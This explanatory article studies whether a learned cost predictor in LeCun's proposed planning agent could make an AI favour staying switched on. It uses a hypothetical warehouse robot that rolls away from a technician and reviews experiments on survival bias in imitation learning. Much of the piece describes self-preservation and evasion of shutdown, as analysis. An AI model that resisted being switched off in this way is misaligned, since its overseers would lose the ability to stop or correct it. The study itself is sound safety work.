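# Can a learned cost predictor teach an AI planner to preserve itself?

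## What are the hardwired cost and the critic, and what is the worry?

An AI agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions, which affect what it observes next. Some agents go straight from an observation to an action. A planning agent instead simulates several courses of action, scores the predicted results and carries out the course with the best score. Control engineers have used predictive models in this way since the 1950s. The score is often a cost, where lower is better. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, usually speak of a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed.

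Designers can write the cost by hand or train a model to supply it. A trained model may assign low costs to situations that merely accompanied low costs in training. The agent's own continued operation could be one of these, since an agent gathers its experience while it is running. A learned cost might therefore lead an agent to resist being switched off. This concern applies to many possible designs, but the discussion has centred on one by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

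*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a cost that is partly handwritten and partly trained. It is a position paper, posted on OpenReview in June 2022 as version 0.9.2. It presents no working system, and LeCun expected that making the architecture work would probably take many years.

The design has six modules. The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data. The world model is trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, searches for the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. The cost module turns any state, observed or predicted, into a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's "discomfort". A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other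 modules to the task at hand.

### One planning cycle

A warehouse robot with a parcel to deliver and a low battery will serve as an illustration (it is not LeCun's own). His planning cycle has seven steps:

1. The perception module estimates the current state: where the robot is, what it carries, how much charge it has left. The cost module computes the cost of that state and stores it.
2. The planner proposes a sequence of actions, such as driving straight to the loading dock.
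3. The world model predicts the state that would follow the first action, then uses that prediction to predict the state after the second action, and so on to the end of the sequence.
4. The cost module computes a cost for every predicted state and adds the costs up.
5. The planner changes the actions so as to lower the total, repeating steps 2 to 4 as often as it needs to.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and then plans afresh from wherever it has ended up.
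7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which later serve to train part of the cost module.

The fifth step is easiest if every module is differentiable, meaning one can calculate how a small change in the module's input changes its output. The planner can then work backwards from the total cost to find which changes to the actions would reduce it. Where costs jump abruptly or the actions are a short list of distinct choices, LeCun would use other methods, such as searching a tree of possible moves.

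In their lecture notes on the proposal, *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) place it between two older traditions, classical control engineering and ordinary reinforcement learning. Control engineering uses the same kind of cycle, but an engineer typically supplies the world model, whereas LeCun's agent learns its own. In reinforcement learning, the environment provides the reward, and the agent has to act to find out what it will be. LeCun's agent contains its cost function and can work out the cost of an action without taking it.

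Planning is slow, so LeCun also gives the agent a fast mode. A separate network learns to imitate the actions that planning produced, and can then act without running the world model. This network can therefore pick up any behaviour that the cost module rated as low-cost during planning.

### The formula for the cost

For a state s, the total cost is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the hardwired cost, the part that designers write by hand and training never changes. LeCun calls it the intrinsic cost. TC is the critic, a trained model that predicts the future hardwired cost that will follow from a given state. Each part is a weighted sum of submodules:

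IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

The configurator sets the weights u and v, and by changing them it can turn the agent from one subgoal to another.

For a robot, LeCun suggests hardwired terms that rise with mechanical overload, dangerous heat, excessive power use and low energy reserves, and others that encourage it to stand up, explore or seek human company. A February 2022 Meta AI blog post, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, also lists damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded rules of behaviour. Several of these terms would make an agent avoid some kinds of harm to itself by design, so the question is what the critic adds.

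LeCun insists that the hardwired part must be immutable, and he is wary of letting even the configurator adjust it much. He writes that simple changes of weight may be appropriate, but that complex ones could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, including any terms that act as safety guardrails. He is willing to let the configurator adjust the critic much more freely. How much the configurator can change matters to people who want to redirect such an agent. A forum post on the proposal, *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, identifies the configurator as the only way humans could change the agent's motivations. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

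### What the critic learns from

The February blog post still listed the training of the critic among the things to be worked out. The June paper gives a simple recipe. For each moment the memory stores the time, the state and the hardwired cost. Training takes a past state, looks up the hardwired cost that the memory recorded d steps later, and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between that cost and the critic's prediction:

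(IC(s at time t + d) − TC(s at time t))²

The critic learns from pairs, each made up of a situation and the hardwired cost some time later. Minimising a squared error pushes the critic's output towards the average cost that followed similar situations in the memory. The loss contains no information about why the cost was high or low. If a full battery usually preceded low costs, the critic can use the battery reading as a predictor, whether the full battery caused the low costs or only tended to occur when costs were low for other reasons.

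LeCun mentions more elaborate versions in which the critic predicts a discounted sum of future costs (later costs count for less) or a distribution of possible costs. He notes that these resemble how existing reinforcement learning methods train their critics. He also allows the memory to hold states that the world model predicted during planning. The critic could then learn partly from events that never happened, and any errors in the world model would enter the critic's training data.

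The critic has two purposes. First, it anticipates long-term outcomes with little computation. Each simulated step takes computing time, so the planner can look only a limited number of steps ahead, its planning horizon, and the critic estimates what comes after. Second, it lets the agent pursue subgoals through a learned cost. A robot assembling furniture might need a number that measures how far the current state is from "the nut is on the screw", and LeCun proposes training a model to provide it.

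The agent may also learn a submodule of the critic from demonstrations. It observes an expert, infers the objective that the expert's behaviour seems to optimise, and uses that objective as a cost in its own planning. This is usually called inverse reinforcement learning. Dawid and LeCun also describe changes in the critic as a model of the influence of culture, norms and other people. The trained part of the cost would therefore hold much of what the agent learns after its designers have finished, even though the critic is defined only as a predictor of hardwired cost. "Learned cost" is a broader term for any trained model whose output an agent minimises, including a critic.

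Some invented numbers show how much a critic can matter. Suppose the warehouse robot simulates two steps ahead, all weights equal 1, and the planner compares two plans:

| Plan | Hardwired cost, steps 1 and 2 | Critic's output, steps 1 and 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel at once | 1 + 1 | 3 + 6 | 11 |
| Recharge first, then deliver | 2 + 2 | 3 + 1 | 8 |

If the hardwired cost were the only cost, the robot would deliver immediately, since the detour takes extra time and energy. The critic reverses this choice because, in its training data, robots that reached the dock with an almost empty battery tended to stall in the aisle later, and stalling had a high cost. The stall would happen after the two simulated steps, and costs beyond the planning horizon can enter the total only through the critic.

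### Instrumental goals, final goals and misgeneralisation

An instrumental goal is something a person pursues because it helps her achieve something else, and a final goal is something she pursues for its own sake. If she is saving up for a train ticket to see an old friend, buying the ticket is an instrumental goal and seeing the friend is the final goal. If the friend turned up at her door, she would no longer have a reason to buy the ticket.

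Survival is the standard example of an instrumental goal in discussions of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later summed up the case for survival as "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which draws on both, adds that for an agent that just has to fetch a coffee, survival is useful only until it has done so.

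Misgeneralisation occurs when an agent behaves competently in a new situation but pursues something other than what training was meant to teach. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares it to human appetites. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly care about things that used to go along with that, such as food and love. A taste for rich food served people well when food was scarce. In a town full of cheap restaurants, the same taste leads them to overeat, though they are still skilled at finding food. That competence distinguishes misgeneralisation from ordinary failure, in which an agent in an unfamiliar place can't act effectively.

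In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agent needed a key to open each chest and was rewarded only for opening chests, so collecting keys was an instrumental goal. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing and the delay lowered its time-discounted reward. The agent was a network that reacted to the screen and had no explicit planner. The researchers also acknowledge that other descriptions of what it had learned might fit its behaviour. Still, it kept collecting keys it no longer needed, and a preference for staying switched on might also persist after it stops being useful.

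### The worry

A critic favours survival if it predicts a lower cost for states in which the agent keeps running than for otherwise similar states in which the agent has stopped. The critic has no wishes, but this difference is enough to affect behaviour because the planner selects the plan with the lowest total cost.

Suppose a technician walks towards the warehouse robot to switch it off. The critic may correctly predict that survival lowers cost. Perhaps robots that keep running deliver their parcels and charge their batteries, while robots that stop halfway block the aisles and incur high hardwired costs. (Whether the training data would show this depends on what the memory records after a shutdown.) A plan in which the robot rolls out of the technician's reach then has a lower total cost than one in which it waits, so the planner selects it. Survival becomes an instrumental goal because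 the critic's forecast is accurate, even though nobody wrote a term for survival into the cost, and a more accurate critic would only strengthen the preference. An agent without a critic could arrive at the same plan if the costs of stopping fell within its planning horizon. The critic lets the planner also account for costs too distant to simulate.

The critic may also keep predicting lower cost for survival when survival no longer lowers the hardwired cost. Suppose the technician has come to replace a faulty wheel, and a second robot can take over the deliveries. Stopping would now lead to a lower hardwired cost than carrying on. But in all the critic's training data, running went with low cost and stopping with high cost, so the critic may still predict a lower cost for the plan in which the robot escapes. The robot would then evade the technician as skilfully as before, but incur a higher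 hardwired cost than if it had stopped. This is misgeneralisation, and a better world model would not necessarily fix it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* considers a nearly identical kind of planner, with a learned world model and a learned reward model. If the reward model has a systematic bias, improving the world model can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

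The critic outputs a single number in both cases, and that number doesn't show whether running away helped lower the hardwired cost or merely coincided with a low cost. The planner treats a low number the same way whatever produced it. Someone watching the robot roll away from the technician could not tell which had happened without finding out what the hardwired cost would have been if the robot had stayed.

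## When does predicting cost teach a critic to favour staying switched on?

Whether the warehouse robot rolls away from the technician depends on how the critic's predicted future cost of running compares with its predicted future cost of being off. Training gives the critic plenty of data about running but often none about being off. The prediction for being off then comes from a software convention or from how the neural network happens to extrapolate. Depending on that prediction, the same critic can favour survival or shutdown.

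### Discounted future cost

A critic that looks beyond a single later moment usually predicts a discounted sum. If c₁ is the hardwired cost at the next step, c₂ the cost at the step after that, and so on, the discounted future cost of a state is

V = c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives each further step into the future less weight. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives two reasons for using one. A discount factor keeps the sum finite even if the agent never stops, and it puts more weight on the near future. With γ = 0, only the next step counts.

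If every step has the same cost c, the agent faces the same endless sequence again after one step. The sum V therefore satisfies V = c + γV, which gives V = c / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the future cost is ten times the cost of a single step.

Many training runs are divided into episodes, stretches of activity that end and start afresh. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual way to fit an ending into the formula. The agent enters an end state that leads only to itself and yields a reward of zero from then on. One formula then covers both tasks that end and tasks that don't. A reward of zero is a cost of zero, so the future cost of an end state is 0. Whether that is a good or a bad result depends on the cost of continuing to run.

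| Cost per step of running | Future cost of running | Future cost of being off | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 10 | 0 | Being off |
| −1 | −10 | 0 | Running |

With a cost of +1 per step, the critic should predict that shutdown lowers future cost by 10, and with −1 per step, that shutdown raises it by 10. Running for ten more steps and then stopping has a cost of about 6.5 in the first case and −6.5 in the second, so the best choice is still to stop at once in the first case and never to stop in the second.

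If being off costs e per step rather than 0, its future cost is e / (1 − γ), and running has the lower future cost exactly when c is smaller than e. The same condition holds for the simple recipe in LeCun's paper, where the critic predicts the hardwired cost at one later moment. Its predictions are then c for running and e for being off, and the gap between them is a tenth of the gap in future cost, with the same sign. LeCun also describes the agent's aim as staying in states with a low average cost, but an average over all future time still requires assigning a cost to the time spent off.

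Both rows of the table are possible in LeCun's design, because he describes pleasure as low or negative cost. A robot whose hardwired terms cover only overload, heat and power use can never have a cost below zero. If its designers add negative terms for a full battery, human company and new experiences, the total cost of an ordinary step may well be negative.

Real tasks mix good and bad steps, so the sign of a single step's cost doesn't determine whether a critic favours staying on. Suppose each step of running costs +1, except the third, when the robot delivers a parcel, which costs −5. With a discount factor of 0.9, delivering and then stopping costs 1 + 0.9 − 4.05 = −2.15. Stopping immediately costs 0, and delivering and then running for ever at +1 per step costs 5.14. A critic that has learned these figures favours staying on until the parcel is delivered and shutting down afterwards,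 as it should if survival is an instrumental goal.

### Adding a constant to every step

If we subtract 2 from every cost in the parcel example, the robot no longer has a reason to stop. Delivering and stopping now has a cost of −7.57, while delivering and running for ever has a lower cost of −14.86. The subtraction doesn't change the task or the differences in cost between running steps.

*Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020), a short technical note, shows that adding a constant k to the reward at every step adds k / (1 − γ) to the value of every endless course of action. The same rule holds for costs. The shift leaves the order of these courses of action unchanged, but it doesn't move an end state whose value is fixed at 0. The following table compares a robot that drives carefully for ever, at a cost of 0.3 per step, with one that drives hastily for ever, at 0.5 per step.

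| | Original costs | Every running step 0.4 lower | Every running step 1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driving | 3 | −1 | −7 |
| Hasty driving | 5 | 1 | −5 |
| Being off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Careful driving has a cost 2 lower than hasty driving in every column, but being off goes from the best option to the middle one to the worst. Multiplying all costs by a positive number would not change the ranking, because a cost of zero would stay at zero.

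Designers may pay little attention to the constant. One engineer might measure discomfort relative to an ideal state, which makes nearly every cost positive. Another might measure it relative to normal operation, which makes about half the costs negative. Their robots would drive the same way but respond differently to the off switch.

When a model learns the cost from people, the data may not determine the constant added to every step. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, describe the dominant method. People compare pairs of equally long clips of behaviour, and the model learns rewards that give the preferred clip a higher total. Adding a constant to every step raises both totals equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But the constant the model learns determines whether an agent should cut an episode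 short. Using clips that run past the end of the episode, with the reward there fixed at zero, would let the data determine the constant.

Extra rewards that designers add to speed up learning run into a similar problem. A theorem from 1999 shows that the best behaviour doesn't change if every state has a score Φ and the extra reward at each step is γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state). Over n steps most of these terms cancel, leaving γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). In an endless task the term for the last state shrinks to zero. In a task that ends, it remains and can change which behaviour is best, because it depends on where the episode ended, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard fix, which is to set the score of every end state to zero. A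 proof that a change to the cost is harmless for an agent that runs for ever therefore doesn't show that it is harmless for one that people can switch off.

### Death in the theory of ideal agents

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a version of this result for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, and no computer can run it exactly. It considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

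The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. If two observations are possible, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of death is 0.1. They prove that an agent which maximises reward behaves just as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. Nobody has to write this zero into the agent, because the missing probability adds nothing to its expected reward.

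Suppose an agent knows its environment and has at least one action whose value isn't zero. If no reward is ever negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, because death has a value of 0 and another action has a higher value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1, the usual choice, and the best when they are between −1 and 0.

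Some designs give less reason to worry about self-preservation. A hardwired cost that only counts harms is never negative. If the end state has zero cost, no other outcome can have a lower one, so a critic that predicted cost accurately would favour shutdown.

Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safety device: an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be hard. They also warn against assuming that practical agents will behave like the incomputable agents they study. However, the end-state calculation carries over easily to ordinary critics, since it only requires adding up rewards and valuing the end state at zero.

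Hutter has since questioned the reading of missing probability as death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. The missing probability could instead reflect ignorance about what comes next, and they examine a rule that values ignorance at the worst case. In one of their examples, the choice between these readings changes which action is better. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives it. Successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If missing futures count as death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If the agent instead fills every gap with the lowest available reward, which is 1, always taking the risk is worth 4/3. Under this rule,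 adding a constant to all rewards also adds it to the reward used to fill the gaps, so the reversal in the table above would not occur.

### Shutdowns leave no training pairs

So far we have assumed that the critic is given the cost of being off. In LeCun's training recipe, however, the agent can record the later cost in each pair only if it is still running. Suppose a robot runs for 100 steps before a technician switches it off, and the critic predicts costs ten steps ahead. The memory then yields only 90 pairs, because the last ten states have no recorded later cost. In those states the technician walks up and reaches for the switch, so they would matter most for learning about shutdown.

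The critic learns the average cost d steps after a state, counting only the cases in which the agent is still running by then. Suppose 100 robots are at 5% charge. Half of them reach a charger and have a cost of 0.2 ten steps later. The other half run out of power and record nothing, so the critic learns to predict 0.2. If each stranded robot had counted as a cost of 1, the prediction would have been 0.6. Missing data can make a dangerous situation appear to have a low cost, and a critic trained this way might steer the robot into it.

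Martin and colleagues found the same selection effect in AIXI, which becomes more confident that its environment is safe the longer it survives. For example, an agent might start with even odds between a harmless environment and one that kills it with a 10% chance at every step. After surviving 20 steps, it assigns the dangerous environment a probability of only about 11%, even if that is the environment it is in. Its death would be the evidence against this estimate, but it can't learn from its own death. The effect covers only what the agent has done, so an agent that has always stayed away from a cliff may still assign a high probability to dying if it jumps.

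A planner may nevertheless query the critic about a state in which the robot is off. The critic, usually a neural network, will still output a predicted cost, but it has to extrapolate because the data contain no such states. Say the recorded costs average 0.2 at 40% charge, 0.6 at 20% and 0.8 at 10%. A straight line through these points reaches 1.0 at 0%. A critic that follows this line will assign a high cost to a robot with a dead battery, so staying on can look better to the planner even though the training data included no shutdowns.

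The critic could also extrapolate the other way and predict a low cost for being off. When the technician switches off a fully charged robot, its battery is full and its motors are still, much like a robot parked at its charger, where costs are low. Which recorded states an off state resembles depends on what the perception module measures. A neural network also need not extrapolate linearly outside its data, so two critics that predict the same cost for every running state may predict different costs for being off.

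### Imagined shutdowns

The imagined states that LeCun allows in the memory could fill this gap. A world model can keep predicting states after a shutdown, and the hardwired cost can score them. The critic then has training pairs for being off, but the scores in those pairs depend on how a formula written for running robots happens to score a robot that is switched off.

Whether the critic favours staying on can depend on the sensor readings a programmer assigns by default to a robot that is off. Suppose running has a cost of 0.1 per step, which gives a future cost of 1 at γ = 0.9. If the world model sets all of an off robot's sensor readings to zero, the battery reads as empty. The hardwired term for low energy reserves then adds a cost of 1 per step, for a future cost of 10. The critic learns to predict ten times as much cost for shutdown as for running, even if the real battery is full.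 If the world model instead keeps the last battery reading, say 80%, and sets only motor load, heat and power use to zero, the off state has no cost, and the critic learns to predict a lower cost for shutdown than for running.

Other hardwired terms could also lead the critic to favour staying switched on. A term that rewards a legged robot for standing up would penalise one that slumps when it loses power. A robot that is switched off would also lose any bonus for new experiences. Even a carefully chosen cost for the off state would reach the critic through the world model, which may have as little data as the critic about robots after a shutdown.

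The same question arises in the planner's short simulations. If a plan includes a shutdown at the second of five steps, the program can either simulate the last three steps as off states and score them, or end the simulation at the shutdown. Ending it there in effect gives the last three steps a cost of zero.

### Four ways to treat the end of an episode

Many critics learn from single steps. Training moves the prediction for a state towards the cost of the next step plus γ times the critic's own prediction for the state that follows. At the end of an episode, someone has to decide what replaces that prediction. The table shows the resulting target for the last state before a shutdown, with γ = 0.9. If the robot instead runs for ever, the future cost is 10 or −10.

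| Treatment of the end | Target if running costs +1 | Target if running costs −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value zero | 1 | −1 |
| Its own learned value, here 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Prediction continues past the end | 10 | −10 |
| Data discarded | none | none |

**Value zero** makes an approaching shutdown look good if running costs +1 (1 is lower than 10) and bad if running costs −1 (−1 is higher than −10). Zero is correct if nothing that matters can happen after the end, as in a finished board game, but wrong for a robot that stops across an aisle and blocks the others. An agent has a survival bias if it tries to keep going because of how a learned cost or reward treats the end of an episode, when the task gives it no reason to. A termination bias is the opposite preference with the same source. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) report in *DERAIL* that many programs for learning from demonstrations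 wrongly give end states a value of zero, which can produce either bias, depending on the sign of the learned reward.

Counting the cost after an episode ends as zero can also hide costs. In a toy problem by Pardo and colleagues, each episode lasts a fixed number of steps. An agent can wait at no cost or jump, which earns 1 but lands it in a trap that costs 1 at every later step. An agent that knows how much time is left does best to wait and jump at the last step, because the episode ends before the trap adds any cost. Similarly, a robot that expected to be switched off in one step would have no reason to avoid leaving a parcel in the aisle, unless the cost included what happens afterwards.

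**A learned value for the end state** makes the cost of being off explicit. The end state appears in the data with a cost per step, and the critic learns its future cost as it does for any other state. If designers later add a constant to all costs, they can add it here too, and no preference changes. The right cost is hard to find because it depends on where the robot is switched off. A robot blocking an aisle should have a different cost from one in a storage room, so the critic needs several off states and a record of what each leads to. A warehouse camera could supply that record after the robot's own sensors are off.

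Pardo and colleagues recommend continuing the prediction past the end of an episode when that end isn't part of the task. Researchers often reset a simulated robot after a fixed number of steps just to give it more varied experience. Pardo and colleagues call treating these time limits as real endings "a common mistake", because it teaches the critic that nothing more could have happened. They set the value of what follows to zero only when the ending belongs to the environment, and otherwise use the critic's prediction for the last state reached.

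The researchers tested the difference on a small grid with a prize of 50 in one corner and a prize of 20 in the opposite corner. Each move subtracted 1 from the total, and each episode was cut off after three steps. An agent that treated the cut-off as a real ending always headed for the nearer prize. An agent whose predictions continued past the cut-off headed for the larger prize even from far away, which is best if time isn't really limited. On a simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. When the researchers instead made the time limit part of the task and told the agent how much time remained, it learned to dive forward just before the end to gain distance.

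Pardo and colleagues extend their method to any early ending that the environment didn't cause. Whether a technician's off switch belongs to the environment is a decision for the designers. If they continue the prediction past every shutdown, the robot facing the technician gets the same predicted cost as any other running robot, and the critic gives the planner no reason to flee or to hurry towards the switch. Two gaps remain. The critic's output for the off state itself is still untrained, so a planner that simulates past the switch is back to relying on extrapolation. The method also needs predictions that are already reliable at the point where the episode stops. (Interruptions by people bring complications of their own, because an agent may learn to influence when they occur.)

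LeCun's simple recipe **discards the data** from real shutdowns unless someone adds a rule for handling them. The critic then learns only from survivors, as in the example of the 100 robots.

Software may also mix these treatments by accident, for example by logging some shutdowns as endings and others as time limits. With a running cost of +1, the target for the same state is then sometimes 1 and sometimes 10. If the two are equally common, the critic settles near 5.5, which is wrong under both treatments.

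### When survival and low cost are correlated

The claim that survival "went with" low cost in training can now be made exact. Take all the costs that the critic uses as training targets. Mark each with A = 1 if the agent was running at the time to which the cost belongs and A = 0 if it was off. Let p be the share of targets with A = 1, and let Y be the cost. The covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, is

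Cov(A, Y) = p(1 − p) × (average Y while running − average Y while off)

Running goes with low cost if this covariance is negative. That requires the data to contain both running and off states, so that p lies strictly between 0 and 1, and running to have the lower average cost. If the memory holds only real states that the robot itself recorded, p is 1 and the covariance is zero, however pleasant or unpleasant running may be. If the memory also includes imagined off states, or designers assign a cost to being off, the sign depends on whether running costs less on average than being off. If being off is assigned a cost of zero, the average cost of running must be negative for the covariance to be negative.

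The same condition applies to discounted future costs if Y is the discounted sum of costs from a running or an off state. The parcel robot meets the condition before the delivery but not afterwards, so a critic that can tell these situations apart will favour staying on until the parcel is delivered and shutting down after that.

A correlation across all the data can also differ from the one within each situation. Suppose technicians mostly switch off robots that are already faulty:

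| | Running | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy robots | 90 records, average cost 0.1 | 10 records, average cost 0 |
| Faulty robots | 10 records, average cost 1.0 | 90 records, average cost 0.8 |
| All robots | average cost 0.19 | average cost 0.72 |

Shutdown is associated with lower cost among both healthy and faulty robots. It is associated with higher cost overall because most of the off records come from faulty robots, which have higher costs. If the critic's input includes the fault, the critic can learn that shutdown lowers cost in both groups. If the perception module doesn't register the fault, the critic has only the overall pattern in the bottom row to learn from, and it learns to favour running.

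Finally, a critic can learn to favour survival from running states alone, through a feature that accompanies survival. Among running robots, low battery charge may go with high cost. So may a nearby technician, if technicians tend to visit robots that are about to fail. This pattern becomes a preference about shutdown only if a plan that avoids the off switch also leads to states with more of the low-cost feature, such as a higher battery reading or a greater distance from the technician. The critic will then predict a lower cost for that plan, even without any data on the cost of being off.

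## What have experiments found about survival bias in learned rewards and value estimates?

Researchers observed survival bias in agents trained on rewards learned from demonstrations. They described the problem in 2018 and tested remedies over the next two years. In 2023, another group found a related effect in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Both groups work with rewards, so higher numbers are better in this section. The agents were simulated robots or moved around small grids, and none of the experiments included an operator the agent could resist.

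### When a learned reward is always positive

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains an agent to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, receives single steps, each consisting of a state and the action taken in it. It estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than from the agent. The agent's reward for a step rises with D, and researchers have used several formulas to compute it:

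| Reward for a step | Possible values | Reward if D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | 0.69 |
| log D | never positive | −0.69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | positive or negative | 0 |

Every formula rewards the agent for resembling the expert, but GAIL programs usually gave the end state a reward of zero by default. Rewards from −log(1 − D) are never below zero, which produces a survival bias, while rewards from log D are never above zero, which produces a termination bias.

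Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, work through an example with three states. From state 1 the agent can only move to state 2. From state 2 it can go back to state 1 or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes straight to the goal. Suppose the agent goes back once before it finishes:

- Moves from state 1 to state 2 make up half of the agent's steps and half of the expert's. D is therefore 0.5, and the reward is 0.69.
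- Moves to the goal make up a quarter of the agent's steps and half of the expert's. D is 2/3, and the reward is 1.10.
- The expert never moves back to state 1. D is 0, and so is the reward.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, and the route with the detour is worth 2.44. The agent earns more by wandering than by copying the expert, even though the discriminator is as accurate as it can be. The direct route would be worth more only if the reward for the opening move were less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal, and here it is 63%. (Kostrikov and colleagues give the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are the same values in base-10 logarithms.)

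On some tasks this bias helps. The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as possible, and a fall ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues trained it with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step had the same positive reward and the demonstrations had no influence. The agent still scored about 1,000 per episode, a third of the expert's score. It did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a network to reproduce the expert's action in each state, so someone who saw only the scores might have thought the agent had learned from the demonstrations. The hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step it stays up, so it would get roughly the same score by standing still for 1,000 steps.

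The same bias does harm when the agent is supposed to finish a task. Kostrikov and colleagues simulated a robot arm at a table with three blocks. In one task the arm had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and in another it had to push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality. With the reward −log(1 − D) and an end state worth zero, the agent completely failed to learn from the demonstrations.

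### Learning a reward for the end state

The algorithm Discriminator-Actor-Critic addresses survival bias by learning a reward for the end state too. When an episode finishes, the program adds a step into an end state and another step from that end state to itself. It marks the end state with a flag and sets all its other entries to zero. It does this for both the expert's and the agent's recordings, so the discriminator can compare how often each is in the end state. The end state's reward rises if the expert finishes quickly and the agent takes longer, because the end state is then more typical of the expert. The reward drops if the agent keeps falling over long before the expert would.

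With this change, the agent quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations on the arm tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues also tried using the end state's learned reward to directly calculate the value of staying there forever. This made training much less stable than having the critic learn the value from the repeated steps.

However, an episode can end in failure as well as success. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) gives the example of an agent that breaks the glass it was supposed to pick up. Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses one end state for every ending, so the time after a broken glass has the same reward as the time after a successful pick-up, and only the steps before the end can differ in reward.

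Jena and colleagues compared the methods on five grid tasks. In two of them, an episode could end early only in success. The agent had to walk to a goal in Empty, and fetch a key and unlock a door to reach the goal in DoorKey. Episodes in the other three tasks could also end early in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red one counted as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent had to open a red door before a blue one, and the episode ended when the blue one opened. In DistShift, it had to cross a room without touching lava. The training data were 1,000 expert runs of about ten steps each. The table gives success rates over 60 test runs, 20 from each of three trained agents.

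| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant −0.69, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With the reward −log(1 − D), episodes ran until the time limit on all five tasks. Agents given a constant negative reward solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor, the same reward gave the agent a reason to open the nearest door, whatever its colour. Discriminator-Actor-Critic opened the red door in 26% of runs, about as often as an agent that picks one of the four doors at random.

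The formula log D − log(1 − D), which Jena and colleagues call neutral, did best or tied for best on every task. They explain why with an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. An agent could copy the expert until just before the last step, then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. This is worth more than finishing if the discount factor is above 0.618, which it nearly always is in practice. If each wrong action instead has a reward of −R, alternating adds no reward, so finishing is worth more at any discount factor.

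The comparison with Discriminator-Actor-Critic is weaker than it appears in the table, because Jena and colleagues wrote their own version of the algorithm and trained each method only three times. Their version learned only from the agent's current behaviour, while the original also reused older experience.

Kostrikov and colleagues had already warned about the supposedly neutral formula. Early in training, the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, so most steps have negative rewards. If the end state is worth zero, the agent may learn to end the episode before it learns anything else. This matters most on tasks like the hopper, where the expert keeps going, but Jena and colleagues tested only tasks where the expert finishes.

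### The same algorithm with opposite biases

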